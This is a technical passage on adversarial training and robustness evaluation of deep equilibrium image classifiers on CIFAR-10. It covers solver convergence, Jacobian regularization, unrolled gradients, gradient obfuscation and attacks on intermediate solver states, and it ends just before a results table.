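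In adversarial training, a reversible solver would let PGD compute the correct derivative of the whole forward computation in one backward pass. An attack could no longer fail because it ignored the solver's path or assumed a fixed point where there was none. It could still fail if the gradients were correct but vanishingly small, for example, and the extra precision would not make the network more robust. Testing doesn't strictly require a reversible solver. As Yang, Pang and Liu point out, an attacker with full access to the model doesn't have to keep memory constant as a DEQ does, and could store the handful of iterations that a typical image classifier runs. The memory saving would matter more in training, which repeats the attack for every batch.

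No one seems to have published an attempt to train a reversible DEQ adversarially. The experiments of McCallum and colleagues cover language modelling and clean image classification. Sato and Iiduka's 2026 overview of DEQ robustness research lists work on attacks, certified bounds and the dynamics of the iteration, but no adversarially trained reversible model.

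## Keeping the solver convergent during adversarial training

The exact gradient is correct only at a fixed point, and an ordinary DEQ doesn't guarantee that its solver will reach one. Adversarial training makes convergence less likely. Some designs, such as the Lipschitz multiscale DEQ of Sato and Iiduka, guarantee convergence by restricting the layer. Yang, Pang and Liu kept the usual layer and looked for training settings under which the solver still converges.

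### The training recipe

Their main model, DEQ-Large, has 10 million parameters and a state made of four feature maps with 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Solver | Broyden's method, at most 8 forward and 7 backward iterations |
| Pretraining | 16,000 steps without attacks or Jacobian regularization |
| Length and batch size | 150 epochs, 96 images per batch |
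| Optimizer | Adam, initial learning rate 0.001, no weight decay |
| Training attack | PGD-10, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, step size 2/255 |
| Jacobian regularization | weight 0.4, until epoch 90 |
| Unrolled gradient, where used | k = 5, λ = 0.5 |
| Final checkpoint | the one with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images |

Pretraining applies the layer a small, fixed number of times, as in a shallow network with shared weights, and backpropagates through every application. This helps because a solver can't find accurate fixed points for a barely trained layer. When Geng and colleagues skipped pretraining for a small DEQ on clean images, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.3%, and the spread between runs grew from 0.2 to 1.3 points. 16,000 steps in batches of 96 are about 31 passes through the 50,000 training images.

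Most of the other settings follow Bai and colleagues (2021), who trained on clean images with caps of 7 forward and 8 backward iterations. Their multiscale DEQ with Jacobian regularization reached 93.1% accuracy with 6 iterations at test time. Without it, the same design reached 93.6% with 17 iterations but only 89.1% with 6. So caps of 8 and 7 were reasonable for a regularized model, at least on clean images.

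In their 2023 follow-up, Yang, Li and colleagues kept the same architecture, optimizer, pretraining and 8 forward iterations. They used the unrolled gradient throughout, lengthened training to 210 epochs including pretraining, and added runs with TRADES, using a penalty weight of 6. On the same type of GPU, their baseline processed 30.2 images per second with PGD-AT and 24.0 with TRADES.

### How training loses the fixed point

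With the exact gradient and caps of 8 and 7, the recipe fails. Yang, Pang and Liu report that every state along the solver's path had a relative error above 0.75, though a figure caption in their appendix gives errors above 1.0. The all-zero starting state has a relative error of exactly 1, because the difference between f(0; x) and 0 is f(0; x) itself. So after eight iterations, the solver was hardly closer to equilibrium than at the start, if at all.

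The accuracy figures for this model depend heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24 |
| PGD-10, exact gradient | 79.97 |
| PGD-1000, exact gradient | 80.10 |
| PGD-10, unrolled gradient | 37.07 |
| PGD-1000, unrolled gradient | 36.39 |
| Square | 5.95 |

The exact-gradient PGD attack did worse than no attack, so the near-perfect robustness it suggests is misleading. An attacker can always choose δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged and gives 78.24% accuracy. PGD raised accuracy above this figure, with a net gain of about 170 correctly classified images out of 10,000. Running it for 1,000 steps raised accuracy slightly further, whereas a working attack should get stronger with more steps or stay level. A gradient that often has the wrong sign would produce this pattern, as it does for the linear layer with a = 1.1 under plain iteration.

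Evaluations can easily hide this symptom by accident, because many attack only the images that a model already classifies correctly. Measured that way, accuracy under attack could not have exceeded 78.24% here, and the result would have looked like remarkable robustness instead of an impossible number.

*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) points out that earlier tests of DEQs relied on approximate gradients, which raises concerns about gradient obfuscation. In this model, the approximate gradient gave a much stronger attack than the exact gradient, whose formula assumes an equilibrium that the solver never found. But the unrolled gradient was also unreliable, since the Square attack found adversarial inputs for another 31% of the test images. Robust accuracy was at most 5.95%, so adversarial training had provided almost no robustness.

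As with a JIIO attack that is cut short, training can lower the loss by making the attack fail instead of making the model robust, and the classification loss does not directly penalize non-convergence. Checkpoint selection adds to the problem. Yang, Pang and Liu kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10, which used the same gradient as training, so a checkpoint could be selected because its gradients were the most misleading.

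DEQs tend toward instability even without an attacker. Bai and colleagues (2021) found that both the relative error and the size of the Jacobian grow during ordinary training on clean images. They suggest that the model is effectively learning to be a deeper network, which takes more iterations to evaluate. A low cap on solver iterations adds to the instability, because stopping far from the fixed point gives noisy gradients that destabilize the layer further. One of their language models reached a perplexity of 24.0 when trained with 30 iterations and 26.0 with 20, but diverged with 15. Yang, Pang and Liu suspect that the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness also contributes, but they ran no experiment to isolate the cause.

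### Allowing more iterations

One possible remedy is to give the solver more time. Yang, Pang and Liu retrained DEQ-Large with three pairs of higher caps and tested the final state with both gradients. The table also shows their model trained with the unrolled gradient.

| Training gradient | Forward/backward caps | Clean (%) | PGD-10, exact (%) | PGD-10, unrolled (%) | Training speed (images/s) |
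|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8/7 | 78.24 | 79.97 | 37.07 | 28.3 |
| Exact | 18/20 | 73.16 | 39.92 | 40.00 | 22.3 |
| Exact | 30/30 | 81.17 | 41.51 | 37.12 | 7.6 |
| Exact | 50/50 | 73.51 | 37.29 | 36.70 | 5.3 |
| Unrolled | 8/7 | 78.03 | 48.03 | 42.67 | 35.4 |

Caps of 18 and 20 were enough to restore the fixed point. Accuracy under the exact and unrolled attacks then differed by at most 0.1 points. Accuracy under Square was 47.20%, so Square was weaker than PGD, as expected. The caps also lowered clean accuracy and reduced training speed by 21%.

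That is a small slowdown for more than double the iterations, probably because a solver can stop before it reaches the cap if it converges. Yang, Pang and Liu note that this model may need fewer than 18 forward iterations. Yet raising the caps to 30 cut the speed to a third, which is odd if 18 were already more than enough. The model trained with the higher caps had probably come to need the extra iterations, which fits the tendency toward deeper networks that Bai and colleagues describe. But each iteration of Broyden's method also takes more computation as stored updates accumulate, so this explanation is only a guess.

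The extra time did not improve robustness. Under the stronger of the two attacks, accuracy was 39.92% with caps of 18 and 20, 37.12% with 30 and 30, and 36.70% with 50 and 50. Clean accuracy rose and then fell. Yang, Pang and Liu report no error bars, so differences of two or three points may be noise, but the results show no sign of a benefit from raising the caps beyond 18 and 20. At the measured speeds, one adversarial pass through the training images takes about 37 minutes with caps of 18 and 20 and more than two and a half hours with 50 and 50.

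### Penalizing the Jacobian

Another option is to make the fixed point easier to find. This depends on the spectral radius of J, the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues. If it is below 1 at a fixed point, plain iteration converges from any state close enough to that point and can also solve the linear equation for the adjoint. Both iterations slow down as the spectral radius approaches 1.

Computing the spectral radius at every training step would be too expensive, so Bai and colleagues (2021) penalize an upper bound, the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries. Even this does not require building J. They draw a random vector ε from a standard normal distribution and add the term

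γ ‖εᵀJ‖² / d

to the loss, where d is the number of entries in the state and γ is the weight of the penalty. The average of ‖εᵀJ‖² over random ε is exactly the squared Frobenius norm, and one draw per training step is usually enough. The extra computation is about that of one backward solver iteration, and training takes roughly 30% more memory than for an unregularized DEQ.

The penalty can speed up the solver without changing what the network computes. For example, the layer f(z; x) = az + bx has the fixed point 10x both when a = 0.9 and b = 1 and when a = 0.5 and b = 5. Eight plain iterations from zero leave 43% of the distance to the fixed point in the first case and 0.4% in the second. Bai and colleagues saw the same effect in a DEQ with 200 parameters that learned a curve from examples. With penalty weights of 0, 2 and 4, it learned almost the same function, but the regularized layers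 were flatter in z and converged much faster. The penalty is no substitute for adversarial training, because both versions of the linear layer magnify a change in the input tenfold despite their different convergence speeds.

Yang, Pang and Liu raised the weight from 0.4 to 3.2 in six stages, keeping the exact gradient and the caps of 8 and 7. PGD here means PGD-10 with the exact gradient.

| Weight γ | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Square (%) |
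|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 78.24 | 79.97 | 5.95 |
| 0.8 | 82.27 | 71.00 | 10.00 |
| 1.2 | 80.64 | 48.71 | 32.54 |
| 1.6 | 78.82 | 62.23 | 23.85 |
| 2.0 | 67.34 | 61.77 | 4.21 |
| 3.2 | 66.70 | 65.22 | 2.72 |

No weight restored convergence. All the relative errors stayed above 0.6, and Square was a stronger attack than PGD in every row. A weight of 1.2 came closest, with a gap of 16 points between the two attacks. Larger weights did worse, and at 3.2 the model had lost more than 11 points of clean accuracy and was even less robust than at 0.4. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, since doubling the weight from 0.6 to 1.2 in the clean-image experiments of Bai and colleagues already lowered accuracy slightly at every cap from one to six iterations. But it is surprising that so strong a penalty helped the solver so little.

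One possible reason is that the penalty is calculated at the state where the solver stops. If that state is far from a fixed point, a small Jacobian there is weak evidence about the rest of the path. Gurumurthy and colleagues applied the penalty at a random iterate partly to avoid depending on the last one.

The penalty is also an average over a large number of directions. DEQ-Large's four feature maps, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, contain 61,440 numbers. One eigenvalue of 3 would be enough to make plain iteration diverge, but it could add as little as 9/61,440 to the average, or about 0.0005 to the loss at γ = 3.2, compared with a cross-entropy loss of 2.3 for guessing evenly among ten classes. A real layer probably has many directions that diverge, which would raise the penalty, but removing the last few would still barely lower the loss.

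Yang, Pang and Liu also tracked the average spectral radius on held-out images during training. For the exact-gradient model with γ = 3.2, it rose far above 1 from about the 65th saved checkpoint, even as robust accuracy under PGD-10 exceeded 60%. For the unrolled-gradient model with a weight of only 0.4, it stayed below or around 1 throughout.

These traces suggest that the exact-gradient model may still have had usable fixed points before the surge, but the sweep tested only the checkpoint that scored highest under a misleading attack. Yang, Pang and Liu left the other checkpoints for future work. Their recipe also turns the penalty off at epoch 90. If the sweep did the same, the surge may have begun only after that, but we can't tell from the trace because it is labeled by checkpoint, not epoch.

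In their experiments, Bai and colleagues found that the penalty with a fixed weight slowed the Jacobian's growth but did not stop it, and they recommend adjusting the weight during training.

### Training with the unrolled gradient

The unrolled gradient kept the solver convergent with the original caps of 8 and 7. Yang, Pang and Liu measured a relative error of 0.04 at the final state, and accuracy was 45.34% under Square, above the 42.67% under unrolled PGD-10. The comparison of relative errors is slightly uneven because the unrolled-gradient model's final state comes after five extra damped steps, whereas the exact-gradient model applies the layer only once more after the solver stops. The extra steps can't explain the whole difference, since the errors were already lower along the solver's path.

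It was also the fastest, at about 24 minutes per adversarial pass through the training images. Compared with the exact-gradient model with caps of 18 and 20, it scored about five points higher on clean images and almost three points higher under the stronger PGD-10 attack.

Yang, Pang and Liu attribute the solver's convergence to the implicit Jacobian regularization that Geng and colleagues had noticed in ordinary training. The best evidence for this effect comes from comparing the unrolled gradient with one based on the Neumann series, which expands (I − J)⁻¹ as I + J + J² + … and is cut off after the first terms. The two gradients are identical at an exact fixed point but differ when the solver stops short of it. The Neumann version evaluates every derivative at the solver's last state, while the unrolled version evaluates each one at the current state as the state changes. In the experiments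 of Geng and colleagues, the spectral radius surged and gradients exploded with the Neumann version but not with the unrolled one.

They left the reason for future work, but the linear layer suggests one. Suppose the solver stops at a distance e from the fixed point. After k damped steps, the distance is

(1 − λ + λa)ᵏ e.

With k = 5 and λ = 0.5, this is 0.77e for a = 0.9 but 32e for a = 3. The loss is computed after these steps, so it may increase if a layer magnifies the solver's error, and backpropagation through the steps provides a gradient that the optimizer can use to reduce a. The exact and Neumann gradients lack this signal because they are computed as if the solver's last state were the exact solution, with e equal to zero.

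The effect has limits. Geng and colleagues observed a spectral radius of about 1 for the damped layer, not for f itself. With λ = 0.5, a real eigenvalue of f can be anywhere from −3 to 1 while the damped eigenvalue stays at or below 1 in magnitude, so the unrolled steps can be stable even when plain iteration of f is not. The signal is also weak when e is very small, though there is then less to correct.

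### Penalty weight, TRADES and weight decay in the 2023 runs

The follow-up shows that the unrolled gradient isn't always enough. Yang, Li and colleagues began with the old weight of 0.4 and found that PGD-AT became unstable and gave poorer robustness. Raising the weight to 2.0 improved training. The same weight had been harmful in the 2022 sweep, where the model scored 4.21% under Square, but that model used the exact gradient. Evidently, a weight that suits one gradient can't be carried over to another. The longer training schedule may also have mattered, because instability in DEQs grows with time.

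Under TRADES, the choice between 0.4 and 2.0 made little difference. Yang, Li and colleagues infer that TRADES may regularize the model by itself. This is plausible for a DEQ because, in the linear layer, moving a further below 1 both reduces the sensitivity to the input, b/(1 − a), and speeds up convergence. But reducing b would lower the TRADES penalty just as well without speeding up convergence, and they did not measure the spectral radius under TRADES, so the explanation is untested.

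Explicit networks usually rely on weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, in adversarial training, but it made DEQ training less stable. When Yang, Li and colleagues tried a standard value of 0.0005 with PGD-AT, the loss became undefined after about 20 epochs, so they trained without weight decay. Bai and colleagues (2021) had similar trouble on clean data. Even a weight decay of 0.000001 failed to stabilize a language model, which diverged after 50,000 steps. They argue that a DEQ's stability depends on the nonlinear parts of the layer as well as on the size of its weights. For example, if a convolution feeds directly into group normalization, halving the convolution's weights leaves the normalized output practically unchanged, so J does not shrink either.

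### What to log

Monitoring an adversarial run takes more than accuracy under the training attack, since one model scored 79.97% under that attack but only 5.95% under Square. The most direct check of convergence is the relative error at the final state, which takes only one extra application of the layer. It should cover attacked images as well as clean ones, because PGD-AT updates the weights only on attacked images. If the share of inputs that reach the iteration cap rises while the relative error is still small, the model is starting to need more iterations than the cap allows. When training uses the exact gradient, the relative error of the backward solve should also be monitored, because an accurate fixed point does not guarantee an accurate adjoint.

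The spectral radius takes more work to measure. Bai and colleagues estimated it with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by J and measures how fast the vector grows. Estimating it once per checkpoint on a few held-out batches should be enough to catch a surge like the one in the γ = 3.2 run. The Frobenius penalty takes less compute and can be logged even on steps where it isn't part of the training loss, but because it is an average, it can be low while a few directions are unstable.

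PGD-10 should run with both the exact and the unrolled gradient on a fixed held-out sample. With 1,000 images, the second attack adds about 2% to the number of images attacked in an epoch. If accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy, the attack is broken. A large gap in accuracy between the two gradients is a reason to inspect the solver. A smaller gap can remain after the solver converges, as in the unrolled-gradient model, where it was about five points. Square is slower because it needs many queries per image, so it makes sense to save it for checkpoints that might become the final model. Yang, Li and colleagues ran it on 1,000 test images to save time.

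Of the checkpoints where the solver still converges, the one selected should then be the one with the highest accuracy under the strongest of these attacks. It may not be the last one, because robust accuracy on held-out images can decline during training even when the solver is working properly. Yang, Li and colleagues found that this decline began sooner under PGD-AT than under TRADES.

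## Testing the trained model with attacks on every state

A DEQ can reach its fixed point and pass the Square check but still look more robust than it is. Neither the exact nor the unrolled gradient follows the solver's path from zero, so an attack based on either one can miss weaknesses in the intermediate states. Yang, Pang and Liu call this a gray-box setting because the attack uses the model's weights but not its full computation.

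The earlier example with two image features shows how such an attack can go wrong even when the solver converges perfectly. Brightening one pixel raised the sum 10p + q by 10 − 5 = 5. But after three plain iterations, the first coordinate has reached only 2.71p, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the same change lowers the sum by 5 − 2.71 = 2.29. If the model takes its answer from this third state, an attack with the exact gradient moves the pixel the wrong way.

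Yang, Pang and Liu found this kind of mismatch in every DEQ they trained adversarially. They ran PGD-10 with the unrolled gradient at the final state, then also classified from the intermediate states. In the unrolled-gradient DEQ-Large, accuracy under attack was 51.90% at the best intermediate state and 42.67% at the final state. In the exact-gradient models, the gap grew with the iteration caps, from 11 points with caps of 18 and 20 to 26 points with 30 and 30, and 37 points with 50 and 50. The researchers call this robustness accumulation and attribute it to gradient obfuscation. The DEQ-Large trained only on clean images did not show it, since the same kind of attack reduced accuracy to zero at every state after the first.

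### Gradients from inside the solve

The simplest remedy is to start unrolling from an intermediate state instead of the solver's last one. In the linear example, three undamped steps from any state give 2.71 − 5, the right gradient for the third state. In a nonlinear layer, the gradient also depends on the starting state, because the layer's derivatives differ between states.

For the unrolled-gradient DEQ-Large, the third state looked the most robust under the standard attack. The most damaging gradient against it came from a single undamped step from the first state. Unrolling from the third state itself gave a weak attack, because it differentiates the steps after that state, while the state depends on the image through the steps before it. Unrolling for many steps from the first or second state also weakened the attack, perhaps because the resulting gradient is for a later state than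 the one under attack.

The other method, the simultaneous adjoint, estimates the adjoint u during the forward solve. Broyden's method already maintains an approximate inverse of J − I, and solving the adjoint equation requires essentially the same inverse. At each forward step, Yang, Pang and Liu compute how far the current u is from satisfying the adjoint equation at the current state, then use the solver's approximate inverse to correct u. Multiplying u by the layer's derivative with respect to the image gives an attack gradient for that step.

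This resembles the joint method of Gurumurthy and colleagues, but the image stays fixed until the solve ends, so errors in u can't disturb the state. The estimates can be useful without converging. When Yang, Pang and Liu tried them one by one on the unrolled-gradient model, the estimate computed from a given state was always the most damaging for that state. PGD-10 took 6.5 seconds per batch with the last of these estimates and 5.4 seconds with unrolling from the final state.

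Both methods produce a separate gradient for each state. The attacker can also average these gradients to move the image in a direction that harms many states at once.

### Reading the answer from a different state

A defender can use the trajectory too. With early exit, the model classifies from an intermediate state instead of the final one. Yang, Pang and Liu chose the state with the highest accuracy under ordinary PGD-10 on held-out images, then used it for the whole test set. With state averaging, the head classifies the mean of all the states. Neither defense requires retraining or extra memory, since a running sum gives the mean.

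The argument for early exit is that a perturbed image distorts the state again at every iteration, so an early state should be less distorted. For the linear layer f(z; x) = 0.9z + x, the state after three steps has shifted by only 2.71 times the input change, compared with 10 times at the fixed point. But the clean state is also 2.71x instead of 10x, so the disturbance is as large relative to the signal as at the fixed point, and a classifier that depends on the sign of the state makes exactly the same mistakes.

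With more than one coordinate, stopping early can change the outcome. For the earlier image with p = 0 and q = 0.3, lowering p by 8/255 reverses the decision at the fixed point, but at the third state it only reduces the sum from 0.3 to about 0.21. An image with p = 0.05 and q = −0.3 has a sum of 0.2 at the fixed point and −0.16 at the third state, so early exit changes its class even without an attack. The third state in effect gives a different classifier that puts less weight on features that build up slowly. That may help if those features are the fragile ones. A smaller shift alone doesn't help, so any gain must come from this reweighting, from nonlinearity or from gradient obfuscation.

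### Results for the two training gradients

Yang, Pang and Liu applied these attacks and defenses to the DEQ-Large trained with the unrolled gradient and to the exact-gradient version with both caps set to 50. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD-10. Each attack column shows the lower of the results from unrolling and the simultaneous adjoint.

| Training gradient | Answer read from | Clean | Final-state attack | Intermediate-state attack | Averaged-gradient attack | Lowest |
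|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled (8/7) | Final state | 78.03 | 42.67 | 59.49 | 51.52 | 42.67 |
| Unrolled (8/7) | Early state | 79.57 | 51.90 | 29.38 | 34.20 | 29.38 |
| Unrolled (8/7) | Average of states | 79.67 | 49.02 | 52.43 | 47.12 | 47.12 |
| Exact (50/50) | Final state | 73.51 | 36.70 | 69.29 | 43.70 | 36.70 |
| Exact (50/50) | Early state | 86.98 | 73.93 | 12.44 | 26.22 | 12.44 |
| Exact (50/50) | Average of states | 75.12 | 39.18 | 68.83 | 45.06 | 39.18 |

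Early exit was the weakest defense, although it appeared to be the strongest under the standard attack. In the exact-gradient model, its accuracy fell from 73.93% to 12.44% when the attack used gradients from inside the solve. The early state's accuracy on clean images was also 13 points higher than the final state's. High clean accuracy with little robustness is typical of a network without adversarial training, and ordinary PGD-AT computes its loss only at the end of the trajectory. The way Yang, Pang and Liu chose the early state also made it look more robust than it was, because their method favors the state that the final-state attack affects least.

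Averaging the states did better than using the final state in both models, by 4.5 points in one and 2.5 in the other. This could be a real improvement, because an attack on the average has to work against enough of the states at once, and a perturbation that fools one state may not fool another. In the unrolled-gradient model, the perturbations that reduced the early state's accuracy to 29.38% left the final state's accuracy at 62.24%.

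The unrolled gradient also produced the more robust model, with a best result of 47.12% compared with 39.18%. But this comparison may exaggerate its advantage, because the 50/50 model was the weakest at the final state of the three exact-gradient models with raised caps. The 18/20 model scored about three points higher there, but Yang, Pang and Liu don't report intermediate-state attacks on it.

AutoAttack was run only on models trained with the unrolled gradient, and it changed the sizes of the gaps more than the ranking. It lowered the accuracy of DEQ-Large to 37.27% at the final state and 25.41% at the early state. For the average of states, the lowest accuracy it reached was 48.37%, so PGD-10 remained the stronger attack there. In the larger DEQ-XL, which has 48 million parameters, accuracy under the strongest attack was 43.97% for the final state and 51.70% for the average of states.

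### The scoring rule

Yang, Pang and Liu score each model by finding its lowest accuracy under any attack for each way of reading the answer, then taking the highest of those minima. This gives the figures of 47.12% and 39.18%. Taking the minimum first makes sense because a defender has to commit to a defense before the attacker chooses an attack.

Each minimum is only an upper bound on true robustness, so the rule favors the defense with the loosest bound. Suppose three defenses all have a true robust accuracy of 40%, and the available attacks overestimate it by 2, 0 and 7 points. The rule selects the third defense, with a reported robust accuracy of 47%.

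The attacks on state averaging may well have been weaker than the others. Yang, Pang and Liu selected the intermediate-state attack for the damage it did to the early state, then reused it against the average. The averaged gradient also combines the gradients of a separate loss at each state, whereas the correct gradient comes from computing one loss at the mean state and backpropagating it through all the states that contributed. The solver runs for only eight iterations, so an attacker could store them all and compute this gradient directly. Neither the 2022 study nor its follow-up reports such an attack.

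The minimum also compares accuracies over the whole test set, but a real attacker can try every attack on each image and keep whichever works. If two attacks each leave a different half of the images correctly classified, the minimum is 50%, but an attacker who uses both can get every image misclassified.

The score doesn't include clean accuracy, which leads to an odd result for the DEQ-Large trained without attacks. The rule selects early exit at the first state, with 1.31% robust accuracy and 38.81% clean accuracy, over the final state, with 0% robust accuracy and 92.53% clean accuracy. The near-zero robust accuracies show that the attacks work against an undefended DEQ, but they are weaker evidence that the attacks work after adversarial training, which is when robustness accumulation appears.

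An evaluation can greatly overestimate robustness, as happened with a similar defense for explicit networks. "Ensemble everything everywhere" feeds noisy copies of the image at several resolutions into a network and combines predictions from its intermediate layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that it had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Because the rule for combining the layers hid useful gradients, they replaced it with a plain mean, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the original model, whose accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the defense's random choices, using more steps and changing the loss further reduced accuracy to 11.3%.

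That experiment used 100 test images and a network without adversarial training. The DEQ defense already uses a plain mean and adds no noise, so there is no particular reason to expect the same collapse. But its 47.12% also comes from attacks that were not designed specifically for the averaged prediction.

### The 144 attacks of the 2023 protocol

Yang, Li and colleagues replaced the hand-picked intermediate attack with a systematic search. They unrolled from each of the eight solver states for one to nine steps, with a damping factor λ of 0.5 or 1, and reported the lowest accuracy across the resulting 8 × 9 × 2 = 144 versions of PGD-10. They left out the simultaneous adjoint because unrolling had consistently produced stronger attacks. At the 2022 speed of 5.4 seconds per batch, with 96 images per batch, the full search would take nearly a day per model on one GPU.

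They read the answer from the second-to-last state in all their experiments. For their retrained PGD-AT baseline, the standard final-state attack left 50.55% accuracy and the strongest of the 144 attacks left 49.45%. With TRADES, the figures were 51.92% and 50.46%. These differences of one to one and a half points are much smaller than the fall from 51.90% to 29.38% for the early state in 2022. The choice of state probably explains much of the change, since the second-to-last state should be close to the final one, and gradients that work on one should work on the other.

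The search also changed which damping setting worked best. In 2022, the strongest attack on the early state used λ = 1, but in 2023, λ = 0.5 was stronger at every starting state. On the most robust of the new models, which combined TRADES with two further defenses, the best attack with λ = 1 left 59.14% accuracy, while the best with λ = 0.5 left 55.18%. Keeping the old setting would have overstated robustness by about four points. Both findings may be right, because the 2022 attack targeted the third state of a different model. Sato and Iiduka still cite the 2022 paper for correct attack methods, so anyone who follows that reference should try both values of λ.

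With λ = 0.5, the starting state hardly mattered, with the strongest attack from each of the eight states leaving accuracy between 55.18% and 55.68%. The 144 attacks are therefore less varied than one might expect from so many. Each uses ten PGD steps and a gradient from a single starting state, and none averages gradients or differentiates through the solver's own updates.

In 2022, AutoAttack was unusually weak, leaving higher accuracy than PGD-10 in 30 of 36 comparisons across DEQ-Large and DEQ-XL. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, had tested it on more than 50 classifiers and, in all but two cases, found lower accuracy than the original papers reported. Yang, Pang and Liu suggested that AutoAttack did worse on DEQs because it overfits to approximate gradients. In the 2023 experiments, it was stronger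 than PGD-10 on all eight models, leaving 47.58% accuracy for the PGD-AT baseline and 50.33% for the TRADES baseline. Yang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the search, which let them avoid the least accurate gradients.

Some of the old problem remained, however. They tested APGD, the PGD variant with adaptive steps, on their most robust model with seven of the strongest combinations of starting state and unrolling length. APGD lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points more than PGD in four of the seven but left it 1.4 to 1.7 points higher in the other three, which only partly supports their conclusion that APGD is stronger. The four combinations where APGD was stronger all used five unrolled steps, the same number as in training. They ran AutoAttack with one of those settings, but the best setting for PGD-10 isn't necessarily the best for AutoAttack.

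Other checks were more reassuring. The Square attack left 67.00% accuracy on 1,000 test images, so it was weaker than either gradient attack, as expected. Transferring adversarial images between models also revealed no hidden weakness. The TRADES baseline kept 50.46% accuracy under its own attacks and 56.66% on images made against a version trained with random intermediate states. If the baseline's own gradients had been useless for attacks, the transferred images might have reduced accuracy more than its own attacks did. Models that alter the input at test time need additional tests.

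Zhang and colleagues tested the attack itself by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then measuring how often the attack found one. The original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed only 60% of these tests. A DEQ's last layer is separate from its repeated layer, so an evaluator could apply the same test to the final state, an early state or the average.

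### Warning signs

Any of the following results means that a DEQ's robust accuracy needs further testing:

- **Accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy.** The attack is broken, possibly because the solver no longer converges, as in the model that Square reduced to 5.95%.

- **Square leaves lower accuracy than PGD.** This suggests that the gradient is wrong at the state the model uses for its answer. Passing the check at the final state doesn't clear the others. The exact-gradient model with caps of 18 and 20 passed it but still showed robustness accumulation.

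- **AutoAttack leaves higher accuracy than PGD-10.** The gradient probably doesn't match the prediction under attack, so the evaluator should try other starting states and unrolling lengths. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar reversal when ordinary PGD with 500 steps left 54.0% accuracy, compared with 61.8% under AutoAttack, before their tailored attacks broke the defense.

- **Intermediate states look far more robust than the final one.** The attack is probably missing them, as it did in the exact-gradient model whose early state later fell to 12.44%. Before using such a state for predictions, the evaluator should attack it with gradients from the steps that lead up to it.

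## Training on intermediate states of the iteration

In ordinary adversarial training, a DEQ's loss depends only on the state at the end of the solve. Yang, Li and colleagues argue that this leaves the earlier states under-regulated, citing Yang, Pang and Liu's finding that attacks can still break the intermediate states of an adversarially trained DEQ. That finding alone doesn't show that the final answer suffers, because later iterations might correct an early mistake. The argument also needs a link between damage to early states and damage to later ones.

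### How clean and attacked trajectories separate

Let zₜ be the state after t plain iterations on the clean image x, and z̃ₜ the state after t iterations on the attacked image x + δ. Both sequences start at zero. After one more iteration, the states differ by f(z̃ₜ; x + δ) − f(zₜ; x). Splitting this difference as for the fixed-point bound gives

‖z̃ₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖f(z̃ₜ; x + δ) − f(z̃ₜ; x)‖ + ‖f(z̃ₜ; x) − f(zₜ; x)‖.

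The first term is the disturbance that the changed input adds at every iteration. The second is the difference already accumulated in the state, after the layer has stretched or shrunk it. Unlike the fixed-point bound, this bound holds even if the layer is not a contraction.

For f(z; x) = 0.9z + x, the new disturbance in each iteration equals the input change. The accumulated term is zero in the first iteration and 4.7 times the input change in the eighth, where it makes up 82% of the separation. In other systems, very little accumulates. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a repeated update that shrinks differences by a factor of about 10,000, so a single iteration nearly reaches the fixed point. Training on intermediate states would have little accumulated disturbance to reduce in that system.

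The derivation assumes plain iteration, but the experiments use Broyden's method. Yang, Li and colleagues present the derivation only as a source of intuition, and the bound can fail for Broyden's method. On the linear layer above, the second step of Broyden's method reaches the fixed point, so the separation grows from one to ten times the input change, while the bound would allow only 1.9 times. In a nonlinear layer, the solver's estimate of the layer's slope also differs between the clean and attacked runs, which adds separation that neither term of the bound covers.

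The argument is even weaker if the solver converges. If each image has a single fixed point and the solver reaches it, the final state doesn't depend on the path, so making the early states less sensitive can help the final answer only through the weights that all iterations share. DEQ-Large stops after eight iterations, so its path may still affect the final state somewhat.

### The random-state loss

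The method replaces the loss at the final state with the loss at a randomly chosen one:

1. Draw an iteration number i, with each value from 1 to 8 equally likely.
2. Run the solver on the attacked image for i iterations and stop.
3. Pass the resulting state to the classification head and compute the loss.
4. Use this loss for the PGD steps on the image and for the update of the weights.

With the average taken over i from 1 to N, the training objective is

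minimize over θ the maximum over δ of averageᵢ ℓ(h(z̃ᵢ), y),

where h is now the classification head alone, θ includes its weights, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε as before. The average is inside the maximum, so the ideal attacker looks for one perturbation that does the most harm across all eight states. If an implementation kept the same i for all ten PGD steps, each perturbation would instead target a single state.

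A DEQ can be trained on its intermediate states without new components because every state has the shape that the head expects. Memory stays constant because the method does not need to store the whole trajectory. These runs used the unrolled gradient, which stores only five damped steps, regardless of the solver state they start from. Computing the loss at all eight states at once would require eight of these five-step sequences. Drawing one state at random estimates the average loss with only one.

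Many of the draws probably change the loss little. In the DEQ-Large that Yang, Pang and Liu trained on clean images, accuracy on clean test images was already 89.63% at the third state and stayed within half a percentage point of its final level from the fifth state on. If adversarial training produces a similar pattern, the new loss differs from the old one mainly when i is small.

Stopping early also saves time, because the solver runs for 4.5 iterations on average instead of 8. Training speed rose from 30.2 to 39.9 images per second with PGD-AT, a gain of 32%, and from 24.0 to 30.6 with TRADES. The time per image fell proportionally less than the number of solver iterations because the unrolled steps and their backward pass remain. At these speeds, the adversarial part of the 210-epoch PGD-AT schedule would take about 62 hours on one GPU instead of 82.

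### Results on DEQ-Large

The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The PGD column is the lowest accuracy under the 144 intermediate-state attacks.

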